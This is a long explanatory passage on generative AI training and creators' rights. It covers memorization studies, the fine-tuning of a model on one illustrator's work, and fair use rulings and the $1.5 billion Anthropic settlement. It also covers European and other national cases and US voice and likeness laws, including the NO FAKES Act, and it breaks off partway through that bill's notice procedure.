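# Consent, likeness and compensation for creators whose work trains AI, and the alternatives of self-hosting and direct patronage

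## What does generative AI take from creators, and what do they ask for?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, music, speech or video on request. Companies build it by training a program on very large collections of existing work until it can produce more of the same kind. Writers, illustrators, musicians and performers made much of that work, and in most cases nobody asked or paid them. Companies then sell the finished systems into the markets where these people work, and some systems can imitate a particular person. Creators (anyone who makes writing, images, music, video or performances, whether or not they own the copyright) have objected loudly, on several grounds, since image generators reached the public in 2022.

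### How a work gets into a model

Developers first copy creators' work, either with crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically, or by downloading a collection that someone else has gathered. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) describes the usual sources. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds over 250 billion pages collected over 17 years. Books3 held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers then remove duplicates, junk text and watermarked pictures, and some keep only the images that score well for visual appeal. This cleaning strips out menu buttons and "like" counters, and sometimes the line that names the author. Big developers often keep the cleaned data for their next model too.

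The next step is training. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. To train a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word the author wrote, and adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Many image models learn to estimate noise instead. The program adds random speckle to a picture, and the model estimates what was added, using a caption as a hint. After enough repetitions, the model can start from pure speckle and a caption and produce a new picture.

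Stable Diffusion, a public image model from Stability AI, is too small to contain copies of all its training pictures. It takes up about 4 gigabytes, and its developers trained it on some two billion captioned pictures. That comes to about two bytes per picture, enough to store two letters of the alphabet.

Averages can hide how much a model memorizes of a particular work. Given the name "Ann Graham Lotz" as a prompt, an image model returned a near-duplicate of one portrait from its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that memorization varied greatly from book to book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the whole of the first *Harry Potter* novel, more than 300 pages, nearly word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long parts of copyrighted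 books from four commercial systems. Duplicates in the training data appear to make memorization more likely, which puts famous works at more risk than a hobbyist's drawings.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, separates three ideas that people tend to confuse in lawsuits. Memorization means the text is somewhere in the weights, extraction means someone has got it out, and market substitution means the extracted copy is good enough to replace a purchase. Cooper wrote the note because prospective plaintiffs were asking about a paper claiming that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counted matches of only five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37 to rule out coincidence.

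Many of creators' worries don't depend on whether a model memorizes their work. For example, an illustrator can lose a commission to a model that has memorized none of her pictures.

### Training, fine-tuning and fetching

People say "AI used my work" about three quite different events.

General training is the process above: one novel goes in with millions of other documents, and out comes a model for all purposes.

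Fine-tuning takes a finished model and trains it further on a small set of examples, which may all come from one person. People use it to make clones, meaning models or outputs that imitate one identifiable creator. This doesn't take a large company, because several developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and adapt.

Fetching happens after training, each time a user asks something. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks which show won best drama at the 2024 Emmys. The assistant Claude writes a few search queries, a search engine returns articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and the system composes its answer from their full text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. News publishers worry about it a good deal because a reader who has the answer may never visit the page.

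These uses leave creators with very different amounts of leverage. Removing one novelist's work from general training would barely change how the model behaves, so she has little to bargain with. A clone depends entirely on its subject's work, so the subject has much more. A site that has allowed AI systems to fetch its pages can later refuse, but an objection made after training comes too late for models that already exist.

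In July 2026, Patreon, which lets fans pay creators directly, began blocking known AI training crawlers on every post while still allowing the search crawlers that bring in new audiences, according to 404 Media's *Patreon Blocks Crawlers From Stealing Creators' Work for AI Training*.

### Works, style and likeness

A creator may also want to control a particular work, a style or a likeness. Copyright covers particular works, such as a song or photograph. Style is the manner that lets a fan recognise an unsigned drawing, and copyright generally leaves it free to imitate, provided the imitator doesn't take substantial parts of an actual work. Likeness is a person's recognisable face, body or voice. The right of publicity covers it in the United States, state by state, and personality rights cover it in many other countries.

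Most of the litigation concerns works, but *Yes, But Not Always*, by Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026), places style and likeness at the root of many artists' concerns. That makes sense for anyone who does commissioned work. A voice actor, for example, may own none of her recordings but earn her whole living from the sound of her voice.

### Hollie Mengert, 2022

In an early case, in the autumn of 2022, friends and fans began writing to Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, about a post on Reddit. Someone had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and released the model for anyone to use. Users typed her name to get a picture in her style.

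For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) spoke to both Mengert and the model's maker, Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comics. Kalu hadn't known Mengert's work until he tried to help another user who was struggling to fine-tune a model on it. The fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. Kalu used DreamBooth, a technique that Google researchers had announced that August without releasing code, because they feared that people would use it to mislead. An engineer at Amazon's cloud business published a working version eleven days later.

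Mengert found the model invasive and told Baio that she would have refused if Kalu had asked. Even if she had been willing, she couldn't have given permission for all 32 pictures. Some were jobs for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, which owned them, and she didn't post those herself without the clients' permission. Kalu would have had to ask the clients too. As far as copyright goes, Disney could presumably have allowed training on its own pictures over her objection, which would have let the model learn her way of drawing.

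Neither permission would have dealt with the use of her name, which bothered her most. She didn't think the model drew like her. She said it had caught some brush textures and colours but missed the expressions and characters that got her hired. Kalu said he had used her name to avoid hiding her influence. When he heard that she was unhappy, he renamed the model within minutes and added a line saying that she had no connection with it. Two days later he released another, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III. Even with the disclaimer, the first model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, still included Mengert's name in the phrase for users to type.

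"Ask the artist" is harder to apply to other kinds of work. Hutiri and colleagues point out that one music track may involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and whoever recorded a sample in it. Nobody in particular owns a traditional song. Consent at the training stage also covers every later use of the model, so they propose asking later. Rightsholders would set conditions, and the system would check each user's request against them before producing anything. That could work for a company that runs its own service, but it would have done little about Kalu's model, which anyone could download and run without going through a company.

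### Consent, credit and compensation

Creators' demands are commonly summarized as consent, credit and compensation. Jack Conte, Patreon's chief executive, discussed all three in a March 2026 video, which the OECD recorded as an AI incident in *Patreon CEO Criticizes AI Firms for Using Creators' Work Without Consent* (2026). He asked whether creators can opt out of having their work used as training data, whether they are credited when a model replicates their "whole vibe as an artist", and whether they are paid when that happens. His answer to all three was "a big fat 'No.'"

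The phrase "consent, credit, and compensation" is older than generative AI. Net Influencer notes that Conte credited it to the lawyer Monica Boța-Moisin, and *Giving credit for "consent, credit, and compensation" where it's due* traces it to a talk she gave in Munich in 2017, when she was concerned with fashion companies that borrow from the traditional textiles of indigenous and local communities. Few of the people who repeated the phrase credited her. ASCAP, the American songwriters' society, included the three demands in its AI principles in 2023.

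Conte asks for consent over the use of works, but for credit over the use of style. Copyright gives creators very little control over style, so his request for credit is for something new. The consent he asks for is fairly mild, because under an opt-out, silence counts as agreement. Many creators want AI companies to need permission first. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports on a British government consultation that drew 10,112 responses through its online portal. Of these, 88% wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case, and 3% backed the government's preferred opt-out plan. People who answer a copyright consultation are not a random sample, but the result is still lopsided.

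Many creators use AI even though they worry about how it is trained. In a survey of more than 16,000 creators by Adobe, which sells AI tools, 86% said they used such tools and 69% worried about companies training on their work without permission. Conte described himself as "both amazed and furious".

In practice, one of the three demands can be met without the others. Mengert got credit, because her name was on the model, but she got no consent or money, and the credit itself harmed her. Patreon's block on training crawlers gives creators a form of consent, since a refusal now has some effect, but it pays them nothing. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate sites without their consent. A charge that the law imposed on AI companies for creators' benefit would also provide money without consent. Creators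 who care mainly about refusing will want different policies from those who care mainly about being paid, even if both sign the same declaration.

### Is anything owed?

One reason to think generative AI takes something from creators is that nobody asked them. An artist told the Copyright Office that it made her feel sick that others could take the art she had posted to build her career and use it without her permission. Her complaint holds even if she loses no money, and a right to refuse would address it.

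Another reason is harm to the market. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, warned the Office of a flood of low-quality substitutes, and American publishers compared unlicensed training to making authors subsidise their own competition. The harm may well be real, but it isn't very closely tied to whose work was used for training. Researchers at Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million pictures released under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse in advance, and reported that it performed comparably to Stable Diffusion 2. An illustrator could lose commissions to a model like that even if her work was never used to train it. If displacement is the wrong, compensating the people whose work is in the dataset would partly pay the wrong people.

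Conte makes a different argument, that creators deserve a share of the value they helped to make, whether or not they lost anything. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2026, he spoke of millions of illustrators, musicians and writers whose work had built "hundreds of billions of dollars of value" for AI companies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The CEO of Patreon blasts AI companies for the 'bogus excuse'*. Publishers told the Copyright Office that no single work is necessary for training, to show that copying without a licence was unjustified. But the same fact suggests that any one work's share of the value would be tiny.

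Conte also accuses the companies of inconsistency for claiming fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, while signing deals with Disney, Condé Nast and Warner Music. He asks, "If it's legal to just use it, why pay?" The question rightly points to the unfairness of who gets paid, but it is weaker as evidence that the companies know they need permission to train. OpenAI's deal with Disney licensed more than 200 characters to appear in its video app, which concerns outputs rather than training. Warner's deals with two music generators followed lawsuits that it settled with them. Companies also pay for material that is reliably good or that competitors can't get.

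The main counterargument is that anyone can learn from published work for free. A young painter studies other painters and owes them nothing, and AI companies and their trade groups told the Copyright Office that training is much the same. Some added that the technology's benefits justify the copying, and that nobody could license so much material piece by piece.

The Copyright Office rejects the comparison between AI training and human learning. A student can't copy every book in the library for the sake of education; someone has to buy or borrow each one lawfully. People also keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training starts from perfect copies and yields a model that produces work at superhuman speed and scale. The library argument is decisive against training on pirated books, but it is weaker for a drawing that an artist put on the open web, where the objection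 has to rest on scale. Reasonable people will probably keep disagreeing about whether scale can turn a harmless use into one that requires payment.

The comparison with a student is most plausible for general training, where the model takes a little from everyone. It is less plausible when someone fine-tunes a model on one living illustrator's work. Even Kalu, who thought his model was legal, hesitated when Baio pressed him and conceded that it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". The comparison barely applies to fetching, where the system copies a page because the user wants what is on it.

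Creators who aren't waiting for an answer have several options. They can use the law and technical barriers to try to keep their work out of models and stop clones. They can license their work, alone or through an organisation that bargains for many creators. They can press for laws that would make AI companies pay. Or they can focus less on AI companies and turn to self-hosting, which means publishing on a site they control, and direct patronage, in which the audience pays them through memberships, subscriptions, commissions or crowdfunding. Direct patronage doesn't require agreement on what training is worth, but it does require enough people who want to pay a particular person to keep working.

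## Must AI companies get permission or pay to train on creative work?

Copying a protected work without permission normally infringes copyright, and training begins with copying. Most lawsuits over training are therefore about whether an exception excuses the copies. The American exception, fair use, is a loose standard that a judge applies to the facts after the copying. In Europe, legislators wrote an exception in advance, and creators can opt their work out of it.

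Neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's top court has decided whether these exceptions cover generative AI. So far, AI companies have done fairly well in disputes over training itself. Piracy has been a much greater risk for them and cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

### The four factors

The US Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors, with no formula for adding them up.

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges care most about whether the use is "transformative", meaning that the copier does something new with the work instead of the job the original already does.
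2. The nature of the work. A novel gets more protection than a list of facts.
3. How much the copier took, judged against what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Fair use is a defence, so the copier has to prove it. The fourth factor usually matters most, followed by the first. Google Books is the standard example of a company winning on fair use. Google scanned entire libraries without permission, but its search tool showed readers only snippets, so nobody could use it to read a book for free.

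### Anthropic and Meta, June 2025

Three authors, led by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over books it had collected. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections. It later bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the digital copies in a central library and chose books from there for training.

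On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled on each kind of copying separately. He held that training was fair use and "quintessentially transformative", comparing the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. He held that stocking a permanent library with pirated copies was not fair use, and sent that part of the case towards a trial. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup said they would have had a different case if Claude had done so.

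Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued because Meta trained its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria also found training highly transformative. Experts had tried to make Llama reproduce the plaintiffs' books and never got more than about 50 words out of any of them. (Llama memorized some other books far more thoroughly, so a different plaintiff might have had better evidence.)

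But Chhabria thought training without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". He wrote that Meta had won because these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and hadn't assembled evidence for the right one. The case wasn't a class action, so the result binds only those thirteen people.

The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup doubted that any later use could excuse downloading a pirated copy of a book that was on sale. Chhabria thought the download had to be judged by its ultimate purpose, which was training. Meta fared far better than Anthropic, though the two companies did much the same thing. Neither decision set a nationwide rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), and other trial judges need not follow either.

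### Ross, September 2026

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training came in a case about legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each one. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from the opinions. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor's writers based many questions on Westlaw headnotes, and most of the "great" answers were passages Westlaw had already linked to those headnotes.

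Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". On 29 September 2026, she and two colleagues on the Third Circuit held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair.

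*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. On the first factor, Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote because the headnotes only went into training. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but both companies used headnotes to help people find law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". The second factor leaned slightly towards Ross because headnotes are largely factual. The third went against it, even though Ross had copied only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's roughly 28 million headnotes. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but used headnotes because that was quicker, and the court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying". On the fourth factor, Ross was selling a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

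The court noted that Ross's system wasn't generative, since it only returned existing text. The decision binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, while most of the big AI cases are in California and New York.

Opinions differ on how widely the reasoning will apply. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Kevin Madigan (2026) suggests it could extend to generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. The group represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, so creators don't all agree about the ruling. Matthew Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had already objected that the trial judge barely explained why Ross's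 behind-the-scenes copying differed from Google's.

The court's focus in *Ross* on what the finished product is for is probably the most useful part of the ruling for creators. A general chatbot has many uses, so its maker can plausibly say that its purpose differs from a novel's. That argument is much harder to make for a model that someone fine-tunes on one illustrator's pictures to sell pictures like hers. No American court has yet applied *Ross* to such a model, and the illustrator would still have to show that someone copied particular drawings, because copyright doesn't protect style.

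### Harm to the market

If a model reproduces a novel on request, people can read it without buying it. Every judge so far would count that as market harm, but most authors can't show that it happens to their books, so the argument has moved to two other kinds of harm.

The first is flooding, which Chhabria called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can help one person produce hundreds of new ones, which compete for readers' limited time and money even if they copy no sentences from the old ones. Chhabria guessed that this would do little harm to famous writers but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Alsup had dismissed the same complaint, reasoning that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books and that copyright doesn't protect authors from that. Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren is nothing like making a product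 that lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

The U.S. Copyright Office took the same view as Chhabria in its 2025 report, while acknowledging that the issue was new. In *Ross*, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, joined by the screenwriters' union Writers Guild of America West, urged the Third Circuit to treat dilution as a copyright harm. Ross was a direct substitute for Westlaw, so the court could rule against Ross without relying on that theory.

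Many creators' real fear is that AI work will flood the market, but that harm fits copyright awkwardly. Copyright normally stops people from selling copies but leaves them free to compete with new works in the same genre. It is also hard to show that unlicensed training causes the flooding, since a model trained only on openly licensed work could flood the market too. The best reply is that the Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. If every developer copied every book without paying, the effect might be large even though each book adds almost nothing. A plaintiff would still need evidence, such as falling sales in a genre where AI books are common, and the *Kadrey* plaintiffs offered almost none.

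The other kind of harm is the lost licence fee. AI companies now pay some publishers for training material, so an author can argue that the company should have paid for the work it took for free. The objection is that this argument is circular, because a fee is due only if the use wasn't fair, which is what the judge is trying to decide. Every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so if the missing fee counts as harm, the fourth factor always favours the owner.

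Courts can avoid circular reasoning about lost licence fees by counting only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". A federal appeals court in New York used this test in 1994 when it ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. The question for AI is whether training licences are such a market.

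Alsup and Chhabria both said no. The trial judge in *Ross* said yes, because he considered an effect on a potential market for training data enough, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). He required Ross to show that no such market existed, as Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* explains, and Ross couldn't. The Third Circuit agreed that the market was developing quickly. It noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI products on headnotes, and it gave little weight to the lack of outside customers.

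Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads this as a general rule against unlicensed training wherever such a market is emerging. That goes too far, because the court had already found that Ross was doing the same job as Westlaw. Circularity matters most when the use is transformative. For instance, a novelist can't stop parodies by offering to sell parody licences. If training a chatbot is as transformative as the California judges thought, the lost licensing fee may not count. Otherwise it probably does, but the first factor would already weigh against the company. So the licensing argument is unlikely to decide a case alone, though it could tip a close one.

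It also gives companies an odd incentive not to buy licences, because each one is further evidence that a market exists and that others could have been paid. The evidence is stronger for large publishers than for individuals. Thomson Reuters has a catalogue that an AI developer might want to license, while an illustrator with 300 drawings would have trouble finding a buyer to point to.

### What the $1.5 billion paid for

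The Anthropic settlement is the largest payment to creators to come out of AI litigation. The claim heading for trial when Anthropic settled was about its pirated library, because Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use. Even so, people often describe the settlement as payment for training. Mills, for example, calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material.

That claim exposed Anthropic to very large damages, because under American law an owner who registered the work in time can ask for between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving any loss. The top figure applies to wilful infringement. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, so Anthropic would have owed around $360 million at $750 each and roughly $72 billion at $150,000. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees and costs. A judge gave final approval in July 2026.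 Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files.

The default for trade books was an even split between author and publisher, so a novelist could expect about $1,500 a title before legal fees. Authors who had self-published or regained their rights could claim the whole amount. Contracts in educational publishing vary more, and claimants there had to state their shares.

Anthropic paid nothing for most of the files it downloaded. Many were duplicates, but the rules also excluded many writers. A book qualified only if it was in one of two pirate collections, LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror, and had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. It also had to have been registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The registration rule shut out many self-published and foreign authors who had never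 registered their books. Illustrators, photographers and musicians got nothing for their pictures and recordings, because the case was only about books.

The payment settled only claims over Anthropic's past conduct with the listed books. It didn't license future training or settle any claim that Claude's answers copy a book. Some authors thought the price was too low. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and several other writers filed their own suit against Anthropic and five other AI companies in December 2025. They pointed out that $3,000 is 2% of the legal maximum.

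Under Alsup's reasoning, a rival can avoid a bill like Anthropic's by buying the books. It can scan and train on a second-hand paperback that cost a few dollars, and the author receives nothing. How companies get their copies may become a larger problem, though. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 for allegedly getting around technical protections on their sites, a claim that doesn't depend on whether training is fair.

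### The European exception

A 2019 European Union directive lets people copy works for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Creators can't opt out when research organisations or museums do the copying. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies building commercial products. It requires lawful access to the work and doesn't apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right to copy it for mining. For work posted online, the reservation must be machine-readable, such as in a robots.txt file.

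Creators in Europe therefore have a right to opt out, but no right to be paid if they don't. Opting out properly can be difficult. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. The picture agency that displayed his photograph had banned automated use in its website terms, in ordinary English. Courts in Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The appeal judges didn't accept that machines could read the ban when LAION copied the picture in 2021.

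Few politicians were thinking about chatbots when they passed the directive, and many rightsholders say it was never meant to cover generative AI. The question has reached the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, in a case from Hungary. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* recounts that a user asked Google's chatbot to summarise a Hungarian news site's article about a singer named Kozsó who planned to put dolphins in Lake Balaton, and it did. The publisher, Like Company, sued, and the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

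Maciej Szpunar (2026), one of the Court's advocates general, gave his advice in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. Advocates general are independent lawyers who propose an answer before the judges decide. Szpunar thought the training questions were inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and because the special right that press publishers have covers only online uses, which don't include training. He answered the questions anyway, in case the judges disagreed, and concluded that the mining exception generally covers training a language model. He reached the same conclusion after considering a treaty rule that exceptions mustn't conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner, which is the nearest European equivalent of the American market question. He warned that some of his views on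 these hypothetical points were provisional.

The Advocate General was tougher on chatbots' answers. Anyone, including a chatbot, is free to repeat facts. But an answer may infringe the publisher's right, according to the press summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). It matters whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, and whether the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. The company is responsible if such copying is part of its business model or if it hasn't taken credible steps to prevent it.

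The opinion doesn't bind the Court. The judges started deliberating the same day and had not ruled by early December 2026. *First Ever CJEU Case on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a law firm's note published by Mondaq, expected a judgment in 2027. Even a ruling along Szpunar's lines would do little directly for novelists or illustrators, because the press publishers' right belongs to news organisations and generally doesn't extend to personal blogs. A ruling against free training might not help creators either. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of legal scholars, warns that a rash decision could push Europe into a licensing economy that serves foreign multinationals and still doesn't settle the questions of creators' consent and pay.

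### Britain, Germany and India

Two European judgments issued a week apart in November 2025 reached opposite conclusions on whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had to drop its main claim about training because it couldn't show that any training had happened in Britain. It then argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into Britain. The High Court disagreed because the model's weights didn't store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, because some early versions produced pictures with Getty's watermark. The judge allowed Getty to appeal the copyright ruling.

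In Munich, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT produced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The regional court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model and that this counted as copying. It found that the text and data mining exception didn't apply because memorizing a song isn't analyzing it. It held OpenAI responsible, not the users who typed the prompts. The first-instance ruling was open to appeal.

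The courts interpreted the law differently, but they also had different evidence. Song lyrics are short, and famous ones are copied across the web. A creator whose work is that famous has a decent case in Germany, but a model's weights probably contain no copy of work by someone with a few hundred followers.

In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. The court set out to decide whether OpenAI infringes copyright by storing ANI's reports for training or by using them in answers, and whether India's fair dealing rules, which are narrower than American fair use, excuse either. It also has to decide whether it can hear the case, because OpenAI says its servers are abroad. Getty's main claim failed on a similar question of location. Companies can often choose which country they train in, and creators can't easily sue abroad.

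### What a creator without a lawyer can expect

Copyright law is unlikely to get creators paid for general training on work they have put on the open web. The American trial judges who have ruled on generative models sided with the companies on that point. The European copyright exception probably covers such training too, unless the creator objected in time and in a machine-readable form.

In the United States, the cheapest useful step is to register work with the Copyright Office soon after publication, for a fee that is usually well under $100. Registration determined which creators Anthropic paid, and without it a creator generally has to prove actual losses, which may be tiny or impossible to show. Creators can also represent themselves before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that can award up to $30,000. But the other side can decline to take part, and an AI company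 with a legal department has good reason to do so.

So creators are most likely to get money from class actions that other people bring. A notice about one is worth reading, because the Anthropic settlement paid people who filed claims. Records of when and where a work was published, and who owns the rights, are also worth keeping. If an illustrator sold all the rights in her drawings to a client, the payment may go to the client.

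Copyright is more helpful to creators when a system produces output recognisably close to a particular work. Every court described here either upheld a claim over such output or left room for one. A creator who notices a close match should save the prompt, the output and the date, because companies often change their models and filters, and the same prompt may not reproduce it later.

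## What can people do about AI copies of their voice, face or style?

Copyright protects works, so it does little for someone whose voice or face a program has learned to imitate. Other laws partly protect voices and faces, mostly in individual US states, and Congress is considering a national law. Style has very little protection anywhere.

In June 2026, Tana Mongeau, an American video creator with millions of followers, saw an advertisement for a new voice generator with a character that she thought sounded like her. She posted, "Why is this like my voice. Help". Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that a co-founder of Miso Labs, which makes the generator, had boasted that it could clone any voice from ten seconds of audio. The co-founder also confirmed that Miso had based another voice on a real person, adding "Pls don't sue us."

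### Why copyright doesn't cover a voice or a face

Copyright protects an original work once someone fixes it in a lasting form, such as a recording or a drawing. It can cover a recording of a voice or a photograph of a face, but not the voice or face itself. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait, so the sitter may have no say even when someone copies the photograph. Under a US rule that Congress wrote long before software could imitate voices, owning the copyright in a recording gives no right to stop someone else from making a new recording that imitates it.

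Record companies can find it awkward to use copyright against AI imitations of their artists' voices. In April 2023, an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and the Weeknd. Their label, Universal Music, had YouTube remove it with a copyright claim based on a producer's spoken tag, sampled at the start of the track. The objection was to the imitated voices, but without the tag the song would have been much harder to remove that way.

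### The right of publicity

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, some by statute and some through court decisions. In the best-known case about voices, the singer Bette Midler declined to perform one of her songs in a Ford commercial. Ford's advertising agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that copyright didn't protect Midler's voice, but that deliberately imitating a widely known singer to sell a product was unlawful in California. A jury awarded her $400,000.

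That reasoning applies easily to an AI voice in an advertisement, but less well to people who aren't famous. Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two working voice actors, recorded scripts for anonymous clients they met on the freelance site Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400. They say the clients told them the recordings were for research or test scripts. They later found what they believed were their own voices being sold under other names by an AI company called Lovo. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their claim that the clones infringed copyright in their recordings. He let them continue with claims under New York's publicity statute, which doesn't require fame, and for breach of contract.

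The New York statute covers only uses in advertising or trade, so a fake song or interview is harder to challenge than a fake advertisement. Free-speech protections also limit the right of publicity in every state. Suing the website that hosts a clone is harder still, because a federal law protects sites from most claims over what their users post. That law has an exception for intellectual property, but appeals courts disagree about whether state right-of-publicity claims qualify.

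No federal right of publicity settles these differences. According to Wikipedia's *No Fakes Act* article, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended one for digital replicas in July 2024 because it found existing laws narrow and inconsistent.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) took effect in July 2024. It gives everyone, famous or not, a property right in their voice, including any simulation that listeners can readily identify as theirs. Anyone who knowingly publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness without permission is liable, including in songs as well as advertisements. So is anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to make such copies. A record label can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. The Act exempts news, satire and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them.

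The law applies only in Tennessee, though, and a clone posted anywhere is available everywhere.

### The NO FAKES Act

Congress's main bill on AI copies, the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act, draws on Tennessee's law, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Its sponsors are Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Earlier versions failed, and this is the fourth attempt in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

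The two senators' revised text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), would let each person decide who may use a "digital replica" of them. A digital replica is a new, highly realistic, computer-generated version of a voice or visual likeness that people can readily identify as that person's. The term doesn't cover a cartoon in an illustrator's style or a remix that the copyright owner has approved.

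Nobody could sell this right outright while alive. A person could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the intended uses reasonably specifically. A child's license would last at most five years, end at 18, and need a court's approval. After death the right would pass to heirs for ten years, and they could renew it in five-year steps for up to 70 years if they kept using the voice or likeness publicly. Keeping an old recording on sale would count as use, so the estates of most successful singers could probably renew every time.

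The bill would make it unlawful to make an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also be unlawful to offer a product designed mainly to replicate particular, identified people without permission, or to market one for that purpose. An unauthorised downloadable model of one singer's voice would be covered. A general tool like Miso's, which can clone anyone, probably wouldn't be unless the company advertised it as a way to copy particular people. The bill expressly protects makers of general tools from liability for what their users publish.

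Mongeau would therefore do better to complain about the advertisement than about the software. She would have to show that people readily recognise the voice as hers, and that Miso knew it was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided knowing. Miso couldn't defend itself by arguing that the resemblance was pure coincidence, because the bill allows that defence only when the person isn't publicly known or their voice has no commercial value. Labelling the voice as AI-generated wouldn't be a defence either.

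Platforms would mostly be safe until someone complained. The process would run as follows.

1. The person, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the replica and where it is. They state a good-faith belief that it is unauthorised and that none of the exceptions apply.
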